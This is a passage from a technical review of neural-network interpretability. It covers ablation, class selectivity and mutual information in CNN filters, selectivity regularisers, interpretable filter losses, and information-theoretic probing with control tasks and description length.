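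In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

The index can miss filters that carry information about several classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information. The results were a little less consistent, with some sign of a relationship between mutual information and importance in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Overall, mutual information was also a poor predictor of importance. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

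A filter's measured importance also depends on the value at which the researcher fixes its output. Morcos and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, fixing filters at their mean was significantly more harmful than setting them to zero. This is surprising because fixing a filter at its mean removes only its variation between images, while setting it to zero also removes its average contribution. One possible explanation is that rectified responses are often zero. If a filter outputs 0 for 90% of images and 10 for the rest, its mean is 1, a value that it never produces and that later layers never received in training. Amjad and colleagues, who studied fully connected networks, found a few cases in which using the mean was slightly less harmful.

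Networks differ in how much they depend on single units. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on partly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on true labels. When they removed units in random order, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster. Among 192 CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, those that withstood removals better also tended to have higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.914.

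Batch normalisation also made networks more robust to the removal of filters. It lowered the filters' selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class, so the average filter carried more class information in the networks that depended less on individual filters.

### Damage to single classes

A filter can be essential for one class yet carry little class information and have little effect on overall accuracy. For example, a perfect detector for one of 365 equally common classes carries only 0.027 bits about the class. If removing it made the network misclassify every image of that class and no others, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 percentage points.

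Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the damage to each class separately. In one network, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, a filter in the fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. The overall loss of 0.2 points is a net loss of 73 points summed over the 365 classes, and these two classes account for about half of it.

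Other filters showed the same pattern. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in the fifth layer, removing the filter lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points, but no removal in the three convolutional layers shown lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Chance does not explain the large drops in class accuracy that Zhou and colleagues found after removing a filter. If removal only reshuffled the network's errors at random, the largest drop among 365 classes would still be above zero, but the largest gain would be about the same size. They found only slight gains, in classes with no meaningful connection to the filter.

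They also removed filters one at a time, each time choosing the filter whose removal hurt a given class most. Averaged over the classes, removing five filters from the fifth layer this way lowered the class's score by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random filters made almost no difference. If they used the same images to choose the filters and to measure the damage, these figures are somewhat too high, but the difference from random removal is very large.

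Across all units, removing more selective ones did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class. Selectivity is therefore a poor guide to how much the network as a whole relies on a filter, but a fairly good guide to whether some class depends on it. It is less reliable for identifying that class, because the class that suffers is not always the one for which the filter is selective, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*.

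In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights predicted both kinds of damage. Calculating this sum requires no images. A filter with a large sum can produce large responses, which gives it more influence on later layers, whatever it detects.

### Comparing filters from different layers

Pooling filters from several layers can reverse the relationship between class information and importance. Suppose a network has two filters in an early layer and two in a late one:

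| Filter | Mutual information with the class (bits) | Accuracy lost when removed (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Early 2 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Late 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Late 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

In each layer, the filter with more class information matters more. But the rank correlation over all four filters is −0.6, because the late filters have more class information and the early ones matter more. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

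Amjad and colleagues propose this explanation for the results of Morcos and colleagues. Amjad's group trained 50 copies of each fully connected network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 35 on CIFAR-10. They ranked the units and removed them cumulatively from the top or the bottom of the list, rather than removing each unit on its own.

When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked in a single list, removing those with the least mutual information did more harm than removing units at random, and the harm was severe in networks trained with dropout. Nearly all the units at the bottom of the list were in the first hidden layer. They detected general features that the next layer needed, and without most of them, that layer could no longer identify the class.

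Ranking each layer separately gave the opposite result. Removing units with high mutual information usually did more damage than random removal, and removing units with low mutual information did less. Kullback-Leibler selectivity generally gave the same pattern, although in the second layer of the Fashion-MNIST network, removing the units with the lowest selectivity did more damage than random removal. These results hold for networks with rectification, but were less clear with batch normalisation and with sigmoid units, which limit every response to the range from 0 to 1.

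Simpson's paradox can explain only part of what Morcos and colleagues found, because they also calculated correlations within each layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which may account for some of the disagreement.

A later paper, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), also found a negative relationship, without mixing early and late layers. It studied ResNet-50 networks, which have four successive modules of layers, trained on ImageNet. In the first three modules, accuracy fell less when the most class-selective filters were removed first than when filters were removed in random order. In the last module, it fell more.

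A network may rely on early filters even when they carry little class information. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that removing filters with a strong preference for edges of one orientation harmed classification more than removing filters without that preference. An edge detector responds to nearly every class, so it carries little class information alone, but later filters use edges to detect wheels or faces.

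### Duplicates and partners

Removing one filter can also give a misleading result when another filter carries the same information. Suppose a layer contains filter B and an exact copy of it, and the next layer concludes "class 1 or 2" whenever at least one of the two fires. Removing either filter alone changes none of these decisions, but removing both destroys all the information. Ablating one filter at a time would therefore make each one look unimportant, although the network relies completely on the pair.

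The opposite happens with the exclusive-or pair from the earlier section, where the picture shows a dog when exactly one of the two filters fires. The first filter has zero mutual information with the class, but fixing its output at zero lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the network then answers "dog" whenever the second filter fires.

Duplication is common in real networks. With ten equally common classes, a whole layer can carry at most 3.32 bits about the class. In a layer with 512 filters, like the last layers of the CIFAR-10 network, filters must therefore duplicate some of each other's class information if they carry more than 0.0065 bits each on average.

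Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units from the 500-unit fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network before it lost its ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of 250 units were active. The network could not classify without those 70, but removing all the others had almost no effect.

Training can lead a network to duplicate information. Morcos and colleagues note that storing the same information in several units can protect a network against dropout. To test this, they trained networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on MNIST images with random labels. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, their accuracy fell much faster than that of networks trained on the true labels.

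*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter for most classes, some for only a few and some for none. Amjad and colleagues report that removing two units together in that study often did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if units duplicate each other. The network may therefore still use a filter even if removing it alone has little effect. Removing groups of filters is a better test, but a layer with 256 filters has 32,640 pairs, so researchers have to choose which groups to try.

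### Entropy as a guide to pruning

One practical use of these measures is pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting units. A good criterion should find filters that can be removed without harming the network. The table applies four criteria to filters from the earlier examples, each paired with one other filter in the same layer. Filter D fires for a random half of the images in every class.

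| Filter and its partner | Entropy of the response (bits) | Mutual information with the class (bits) | Entropy of the response given the partner's response (bits) | Class information that the filter adds to its partner (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, with an exact copy | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| B, with a filter for the same classes and independent errors | 1 | 0.531 | 0.680 | 0.211 |
| Either filter of the exclusive-or pair, with the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
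| D, with B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish between any of these filters. If we pruned by mutual information, we would delete one filter of the exclusive-or pair and keep both copies of B. Conditional entropy given the partner's response identifies the copy, but it also ranks the useless filter D as highly as the exclusive-or filter. (This differs from H(Y|C), the conditional entropy given the class.) Only the last column, the conditional mutual information between the filter and the class given the partner's response, gives the right answer in every row.

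In a real layer, the "partner" would be all the remaining filters, so we would have to estimate the information in hundreds of responses at once. We would also have to repeat the calculation after each deletion. Both copies of B score 0 at first, but once one is deleted, the other adds 0.531 bits.

Amjad and colleagues draw three practical conclusions from their experiments. Anyone who prunes by an information measure should rank units within each layer, because pruning from a single ranking of the whole network may delete most of an early layer. Deeper layers can often lose more units because they contain more duplicates. Different layers may need different measures.

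They also note that an earlier method, which removed units with low entropy or small weights, performed satisfactorily only after retraining. Retraining lets the remaining units compensate for the deleted ones. If a network recovers its accuracy after retraining, the deleted filters were replaceable, but the original network may still have relied on them.

### Training networks to be less selective

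Ablation has another limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos emphasise. It removes a filter from a network that developed with that filter in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective filters at all. They therefore changed the training itself, by adding a term to the loss that rewards or penalises class selectivity:

loss = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c − α · μ_SI

The first part is the usual cross-entropy, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the network's probability for class c. The second part contains the average selectivity

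μ_SI = (1/L) Σₗ (1/Uₗ) Σᵤ SIᵤ

where SIᵤ is the class selectivity index of filter u, Uₗ is the number of filters in layer l, and L is the number of layers. The formula averages within each layer first, so that large layers don't dominate. The output layer is excluded because its units have to be selective. Training lowers the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With α = −1, for example, an average index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

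Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and two networks on CIFAR-10. They repeated each setting with 20 random starting points. The table shows the results of discouraging selectivity.

| Network | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
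| ResNet20 | divided by about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20 | divided by about 20 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16-like network | divided by 5 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16-like network | divided by 10 | about 1 point lower |

Encouraging selectivity in ResNet18 lowered accuracy significantly even at the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. They conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and can limit it.

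This doesn't mean that the filters can work without class information. In the accurate networks, every layer that later layers depend on must, taken as a whole, carry plenty of it, because later layers can't restore what an earlier one has lost. A filter with a selectivity index of zero can still determine the class. Penalising the mutual information between each filter and the class would test whether individual filters need class information, but this regulariser doesn't penalise it directly.

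A network could also lower the index without changing what its filters detect. It could add a constant to a filter's responses, which the next layer could cancel by adjusting its biases. Or it could spread selectivity over combinations of filters, which an index computed on single filters would not measure.

Leavitt and Morcos checked for such evasions in two ways. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores shifts, rotations and stretches of a layer's responses. Networks trained with a penalty on selectivity differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than shift or rotate the responses. Second, they searched for the weighted combinations of filters with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, but stayed above the selectivity of individual filters. Some of the missing selectivity may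 therefore have moved into combinations of filters, but not all of it.

### Selectivity in the first epoch

If networks don't need class-selective filters, it is unclear why ordinary training produces them. To investigate, Ranadive and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs and calculated the selectivity of every filter after each epoch. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In the first three modules, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and levelled off, but it stayed high in the last module.

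Ablation gave some evidence that the early peak matters. In the first and third modules, removing selective filters hurt accuracy more during the early epochs than later. The trend was less clear in the second module. But even at the peak, removing random filters from these modules hurt accuracy more than removing the selective ones.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied the selectivity regulariser to the first three modules with α = −20, a strong penalty. Applying it from the start of training lowered accuracy throughout. When it started after epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the network did almost as well as one without the penalty, so only the first epoch seems to be critical. With α = −1, it made little difference whether the penalty started immediately or later, which fits the mild or even beneficial effects that Leavitt and Morcos found with weak penalties.

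The damage might come from disturbing an untrained network rather than from the lack of selectivity. With α = −20, an average index of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss, almost as much as the cross-entropy of random guessing among 1,000 classes (6.9 nats). The penalty's size can't be the whole explanation, because the same penalty did little harm from epoch 1 onward, when the cross-entropy was already lower. But a network with random weights may be easier to disrupt. A penalty of similar strength on some property unrelated to class would be a useful control.

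When Ranadive and colleagues switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered from the damage over 20 or more epochs. Encouraging extra selectivity early in training brought no benefit.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective filters begin as crude shortcuts. Early in training, the network's first and last layers respond to images in very similar ways, which suggests that the network is still close to a linear function of its input. Later layers may then just pass on class differences that the early filters have found. The first and last layers become less alike as training continues, and the selective filters that remain in the early modules may be left over from this phase. They acknowledge that they don't know how the early selectivity helps training.

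### A filter loss based on mutual information

Other researchers have made filters more specific so that people can understand them. Zhang, Wu and Zhu, in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, designed a loss that pushes each filter in the top convolutional layers to respond to a single part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat. Their training images are labeled by class but not by part. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, restate the loss as the mutual information between a filter's feature map and the location of its part.

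In an n × n feature map, the part may be at any of n² positions or missing from the image. Let Ω stand for these n² + 1 possibilities and X for the feature map after rectification. The filter loss is

Loss = −I(X;Ω) = −Σ_μ p(μ) Σₓ p(x|μ) log [p(x|μ) / p(x)]

where μ is one of the possibilities and x is one feature map. Lowering the loss raises the mutual information, so that the map reveals as clearly as possible where the part is.

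To calculate p(x|μ), Zhang and colleagues compare the map with a template for each possibility. The template for a position has its highest value there, and its values fall steadily with distance until they reach an equally large negative value. In a map of 13 × 13 positions they reach zero between three and four steps from the peak and the negative limit at seven. The template for a missing part is negative everywhere. The fit is

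p(x|μ) = exp(Σ x_ij t_ij) / Z_μ

where t_ij are the values of the template and Z_μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A map with a single peak fits the template centred on that peak well. If there is an equally strong peak seven steps away, the positive and negative products cancel, and the fit is no better than that of a blank map. The loss therefore discourages a filter from responding in several places at once.

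The connection with conditional entropy follows from the definition of mutual information:

I(X;Ω) = H(Ω) − H(Ω|X)

Zhang and colleagues fix the probabilities p(μ) in advance, so H(Ω) is constant and the loss falls only when H(Ω|X) does. Finding the part means answering two questions: whether it is present and, if so, where. Let Ω′ be the answer to the first question, and let Ω⁺ be the position of a part that is present. The uncertainty then splits into

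H(Ω|X) = H(Ω′|X) + Σₓ p(Ω⁺,x) H(Ω⁺|X=x)

Here p(Ω⁺,x) is the probability that the map is x and the part is present. Suppose that, given a map, there is a 20% chance that the part is missing and a 40% chance that it is at each of two positions. The uncertainty about whether the part is present is 0.72 bits. If it is present, the uncertainty about its position is 1 bit. This is weighted by the 80% chance that the part is present, so the total is 0.72 + 0.8 = 1.52 bits.

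Zhang and colleagues call the first term inter-category entropy because they treat a missing part as a sign that the image belongs to another category. This entropy is low when the map shows clearly whether the image belongs to the filter's category. The second term, spatial entropy, is low when the filter responds in only one place. Both terms measure uncertainty about the object given the response, so they resemble H(C|Y) rather than H(Y|C).

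Zhang and colleagues use the class labels in an approximation when they adjust the weights, not in the formula for the loss. They assign each filter to the category whose images activate it most. They push the filter's map towards the template centred on its strongest response if the image belongs to that category, and towards the template for a missing part if it doesn't.

The loss value doesn't estimate how much information a trained filter carries. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues treated all n² + 1 possibilities as equally likely, so for a 13 × 13 map the probability that the part is missing is only 1 in 170. But in a task with six kinds of animal, most images don't show the filter's category.

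### Clearer filters, less accurate networks

Zhang and colleagues applied the loss to AlexNet and three VGG networks. They changed the top convolutional layer and added another layer of the same kind above it. They also added a mask that multiplies each map by the template centred on its strongest response to suppress responses elsewhere.

A filter counted as matching a part of an animal in an image if the overlap between its strongest responses and the part was at least a fifth of their combined area. A filter's score is the share of images in which it matched its best part. For networks that distinguished one kind of animal from other images, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet and from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16. The scores come from masked maps, so some of the improvement could be due to the mask.

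Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the distance between a filter's strongest response and landmarks such as the animal's head varied from image to image. A low value suggests that the filter follows the same part. In the 2019 paper they added controls, which help to separate the causes of the improvement:

| Network | Ordinary network with an extra layer | Mask without the filter loss | Mask and filter loss |
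| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the mask. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that the filter loss did reduce the variation in the lower of the two changed layers in VGG-16. The loss had a clearer effect on how concentrated the maps were before masking. In VGG-16, the share of a filter's total response near its peak was 0.57 with the loss and 0.37 without it. In VGG-M, the shares were 0.47 and 0.25.

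The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When the networks distinguished six kinds of animal with a softmax output, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.0% in VGG-M and from 89.7% to 91.6% in VGG-16. The ordinary networks in this comparison lacked the extra layer, so the filter loss may not have caused the improvement. When the task was telling one kind of animal from other images, the ordinary networks did better. With VGG-16 and the same collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4%, more than tripling the error rate.

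Zhang and colleagues also compared single filters with the whole network at telling birds from random images. For each filter in the top layer, they classified images by the filter's strongest response, using the best possible threshold, and then averaged the accuracy over the filters.

| Network | Average single filter, ordinary (%) | Average single filter, interpretable (%) | Whole network, ordinary (%) | Whole network, interpretable (%) |
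| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 68.7 | 75.1 | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| VGG-M | 69.9 | 80.2 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| VGG-16 | 72.1 | 82.4 | 98.9 | 96.5 |

If bird images and other images are equally common and both kinds of error are equally frequent, a filter with 72.1% accuracy carries 0.15 bits about the class, and one with 82.4% accuracy carries 0.33 bits. The typical VGG-16 filter thus became about twice as informative, while the network made more than twice as many errors.

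Duplication among filters could explain this. When Zhang and colleagues labelled the filters of a network trained to recognise cats, 56% responded to the eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. Each of these filters is informative about cats, but many provide the same evidence, and together they provide little when the cat's face is hidden.

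## How the measures compare with probing and other interpretability methods

Researchers usually train a probe to find out what information a whole layer contains. A probe is a separate classifier that predicts a label from the layer's responses while the network's weights stay fixed. It can use hundreds of filters at once, and its loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the responses and the label.

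### What a probe's loss guarantees

Suppose a probe gives probability q(c|y) to class c when the response is y, while the true probability is p(c|y). Averaged over new images, its cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

average of −log₂ q(c|y) = H(C|Y) + average of D(y)

where

D(y) = Σ p(c|y) log₂ [p(c|y) / q(c|y)]

D(y) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so the loss can't be lower than H(C|Y). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use this to derive the bound

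I(Y;C) ≥ H(C) − loss

With ten equally common classes, the class entropy H(C) is 3.32 bits. If a probe has a loss of 0.8 bits on new images, the responses carry at least 3.32 − 0.8 = 2.52 bits about the class. The true value is between 2.52 and 3.32 bits, and a better probe might narrow the range. Most software reports the loss in nats. A loss of 0.8 nats is 1.15 bits, so the lower bound would be only 2.17 bits.

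Like the held-out estimate for histograms, the bound requires images that the probe has not trained on. Even then, the measured loss has a margin of error because it is an average over a finite sample. If a badly calibrated probe is often confident and wrong, its loss may exceed 3.32 bits. The bound is then negative, which makes it useless because mutual information is never negative.

Many papers report only accuracy, but this gives a bound too. For a given error rate e, the remaining uncertainty about the class is greatest when the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other classes. With M equally common classes, a result called Fano's inequality therefore gives

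I(Y;C) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of whether the answer is wrong. A probe with 90% accuracy on ten classes guarantees 2.54 bits.

### Why probes do better on later layers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes on many layers of a ResNet-50 that had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. By Fano's inequality, these errors imply at least 0.02 bits of class information at the input and at least 5.98 bits at the last block. But by the data processing inequality, later layers cannot hold more class information than earlier ones, so the increase in this lower bound does not mean that the information itself increased.

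The two facts are compatible because a probe's lower bound on class information can be far below the true value, and later layers make that information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person couldn't quickly recognize the lion from it.

This is clearest in their experiment with a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, in which they placed probes throughout the network before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, although all the network's weights were random. If we treat the digits as equally common, these error rates guarantee 2.67 and 3.12 bits of information about the digit. The random layers computed everything from the pixels, so the pixels must also carry at least 3.12 bits. A probe on a later layer therefore gives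 a valid lower bound for every complete layer before it, often a higher one than the earlier layer's own probe gives.

The largest improvement came at the first rectification. A convolution alone can't help a linear probe, because the probe's output would still be a weighted sum of the pixels.

The ResNet-50 result is harder to interpret because Alain and Bengio pooled each feature map to a single number to keep the probes small. The input has only three colour channels, so its probe apparently received three numbers per image, while the probes on the last blocks received 2,048. Pooling also discards part of each layer, so the class information in the pooled values can actually increase with depth. But the number of channels does not explain the whole improvement. The error fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks with 1,024 channels each, and it fell only from 88% to 87% where the network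 first doubled its channels, from 256 to 512.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(C|Y) be the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach when it sees the response, and H_V(C) the lowest it can reach without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

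I_V(Y→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Y)

If the family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, it is usually less. Xu and colleagues require each family to include predictors that ignore the response, which ensures usable information is never negative.

The earlier exclusive-or pair, where the picture shows a dog when exactly one of the filters y₁ and y₂ fires, illustrates the difference. Suppose the next layer computes a = y₁ + y₂ and b = max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 1).

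| y₁ | y₂ | a | b | a − 2b | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cat |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | dog |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | dog |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | cat |

The best linear classifier on y₁ and y₂ gives every picture a 50% chance of showing a dog, so its loss is 1 bit and the linearly usable information is zero. In the next layer, a − 2b is 1 for every dog and 0 for every cat. A linear classifier with the score 20(a − 2b) − 10 has a loss below 0.0001 bits, and larger weights would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The linearly usable information therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit between the layers, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

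For a decision tree with two levels of splits, the usable information is 1 bit in both layers, so whether the second layer adds anything depends on which model reads it. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such an increase in usable information does not violate the data processing inequality, since a feature makes existing information more usable without creating any. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which lets a reader learn more from it but adds nothing that the encrypted text did not already determine.

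Usable information also comes with an estimation guarantee that mutual information lacks in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from a finite sample is probably close to the true value if the family is simple enough, but their error bound can be loose. One of its terms is 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where B limits the size of the log-probabilities, N is the number of images and 1 − 2δ is the confidence. With B = 10 nats, 10,000 images and 90% confidence, this term alone is 0.71 bits.

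Researchers have since applied the definition to networks in training and to comparisons between networks. Kleinman and colleagues (2021) found in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* that networks encode meaningful information the task does not need early in training, and later discard it. This is a reason to probe copies of the network saved during training, as well as the final one, when studying unseen classes.

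In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) treat two layers as equivalent for a task if neither adds information about the label once the other is known. They prove that equivalence for a detailed task implies equivalence for any coarser one. For instance, if two networks' layers are equivalent for identifying dog breeds, they are also equivalent for telling dogs from other animals. The reverse does not follow, so layers that are equivalent for the training labels may still differ in what they retain about finer ones.

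### How powerful should a probe be?

Language-model researchers argued for a long time about which family V to use for probes that predict grammatical labels from a model's responses to words. Their arguments also apply to images, but their experimental results may not hold there.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve the control task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity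 (unrelated to the class selectivity index) as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one does almost as well on random tags. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

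Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe cannot be too good. If the aim is to measure mutual information, the strongest probe gives the tightest bound, and learning the task is the same as finding the information. They also object that the ideal way to solve a control task is pure memorisation, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising.

Their argument is right about the bound. A word's random tag depends only on the word, so a response that identifies the word contains information about the tag, which the large probe extracts. But the same argument makes the quantity less interesting. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if a model gives every sentence a distinct representation, that representation contains exactly as much grammatical information as the sentence, whatever the model has learned. Achille and colleagues make a similar point about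 networks in general, that any invertible function of the input trivially keeps all the information about the task.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend that research turn to how easily information can be extracted. Their comparison of BERT, whose representation of a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which represents each word the same way in every sentence, shows why. In theory, BERT can't contain less information about the part of speech than fastText. In English, their best probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, but in Basque they left 0.36 bits with BERT and only 0.29 with fastText. Each probe gives a valid lower bound on the information in a representation, but the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the difference in information. If probes give lower bounds of 2.0 and 2.5 bits for two layers of filters, the second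 layer may not contain more information than the first.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure of ease. Imagine that one person knows the responses and the labels, and must send the labels to someone who knows only the responses. The description length is the number of bits this takes, including the cost of conveying the probe. In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits the labels in blocks:

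1. Send the first block without any probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
2. Let both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use that probe to encode the next block, at a cost equal to its cross-entropy loss on the block.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the labels have been sent.

Suppose there are 1,000 images in ten classes, sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 332 bits. With layer P, the probe's loss on the next three blocks is 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8 bits per image, so the total is 332 + 150 + 200 + 480 = 1,162 bits. With layer Q, the losses are 2.8, 2.0 and 0.8 bits, and the total is 1,492 bits. The probe reaches the same final loss on both layers, so that loss alone doesn't show that the probe needs fewer examples to learn from P.

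Voita and Titov applied the measure to ELMo, using a large probe of the kind that had shown low selectivity. The lengths below come from their other version of the measure, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Description length of real tags (kilobits) | Description length of random tags (kilobits) |
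| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

In layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. The description lengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not, so researchers don't need to search for a probe of the right size.

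Later papers did not settle the matter. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends using some randomised control rather than plain cross-entropy, and argues that controlling the labels is equivalent to controlling the representations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's criterion, but a different test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode a random labelling.

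Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to account for a known confounder. Its probes predict whether a language model's internal state will recover the right answer when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Earlier states tend to succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes for the layers in the paper's main analysis still did better on the real labels.

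In a control task for images, the random labels have to belong to something that recurs across images, as words recur in text. If every photograph gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new photographs, so the control always scores at chance. With 100 breeds of animal, for example, one could assign each breed at random to one of ten groups and test whether the probe predicts the groups for new photographs. With brain scans from several hospitals, one could shuffle the diagnoses within each hospital, which would expose a probe that merely recognises the scanner.

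The right probe depends on the question. To set a lower bound on the class information in a layer, researchers should use the strongest probe available and test it on new images. A probe meant to measure what the network's next step can use should resemble that step, so a linear probe suits the last layer before the class scores.

### A forest on CENT features is a probe

The random forests that Chaddad and colleagues trained on CENT features are also probes, but they take entropies as input instead of the response maps. Any class information a forest finds in the entropies must also be in the maps. If a forest had a loss of 0.6 bits on two equally common classes, both the entropies and the maps would carry at least 0.4 bits of information about the class. Even if the forest failed, it could still be possible to identify the class perfectly from the maps.

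Chaddad and colleagues report AUCs, which don't directly give such a bound. Calculating the loss would take little extra work, but a forest's raw vote shares are unsuitable as probabilities. For example, if none of 100 trees votes for the correct class, the loss for that image is infinite. With two classes, adding one vote to each raises the correct class's probability to 1/102, which gives a loss of 6.67 bits.

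The network's softmax output is also a reading of the responses, by a linear classifier with weights fixed by the original training. When CENT features outperform that output, the higher AUC means that the forest extracted more class information from the entropies than those weights extracted from the last layer, not that the entropies contain more of it.

Usable information suggests a more direct test of entropy as a feature. Let M be the mean response of each map and E its entropy, and let V be the family of forests. What the entropy adds to the mean is

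I_V(E→C | M) = H_V(C|M) − H_V(C|M,E)

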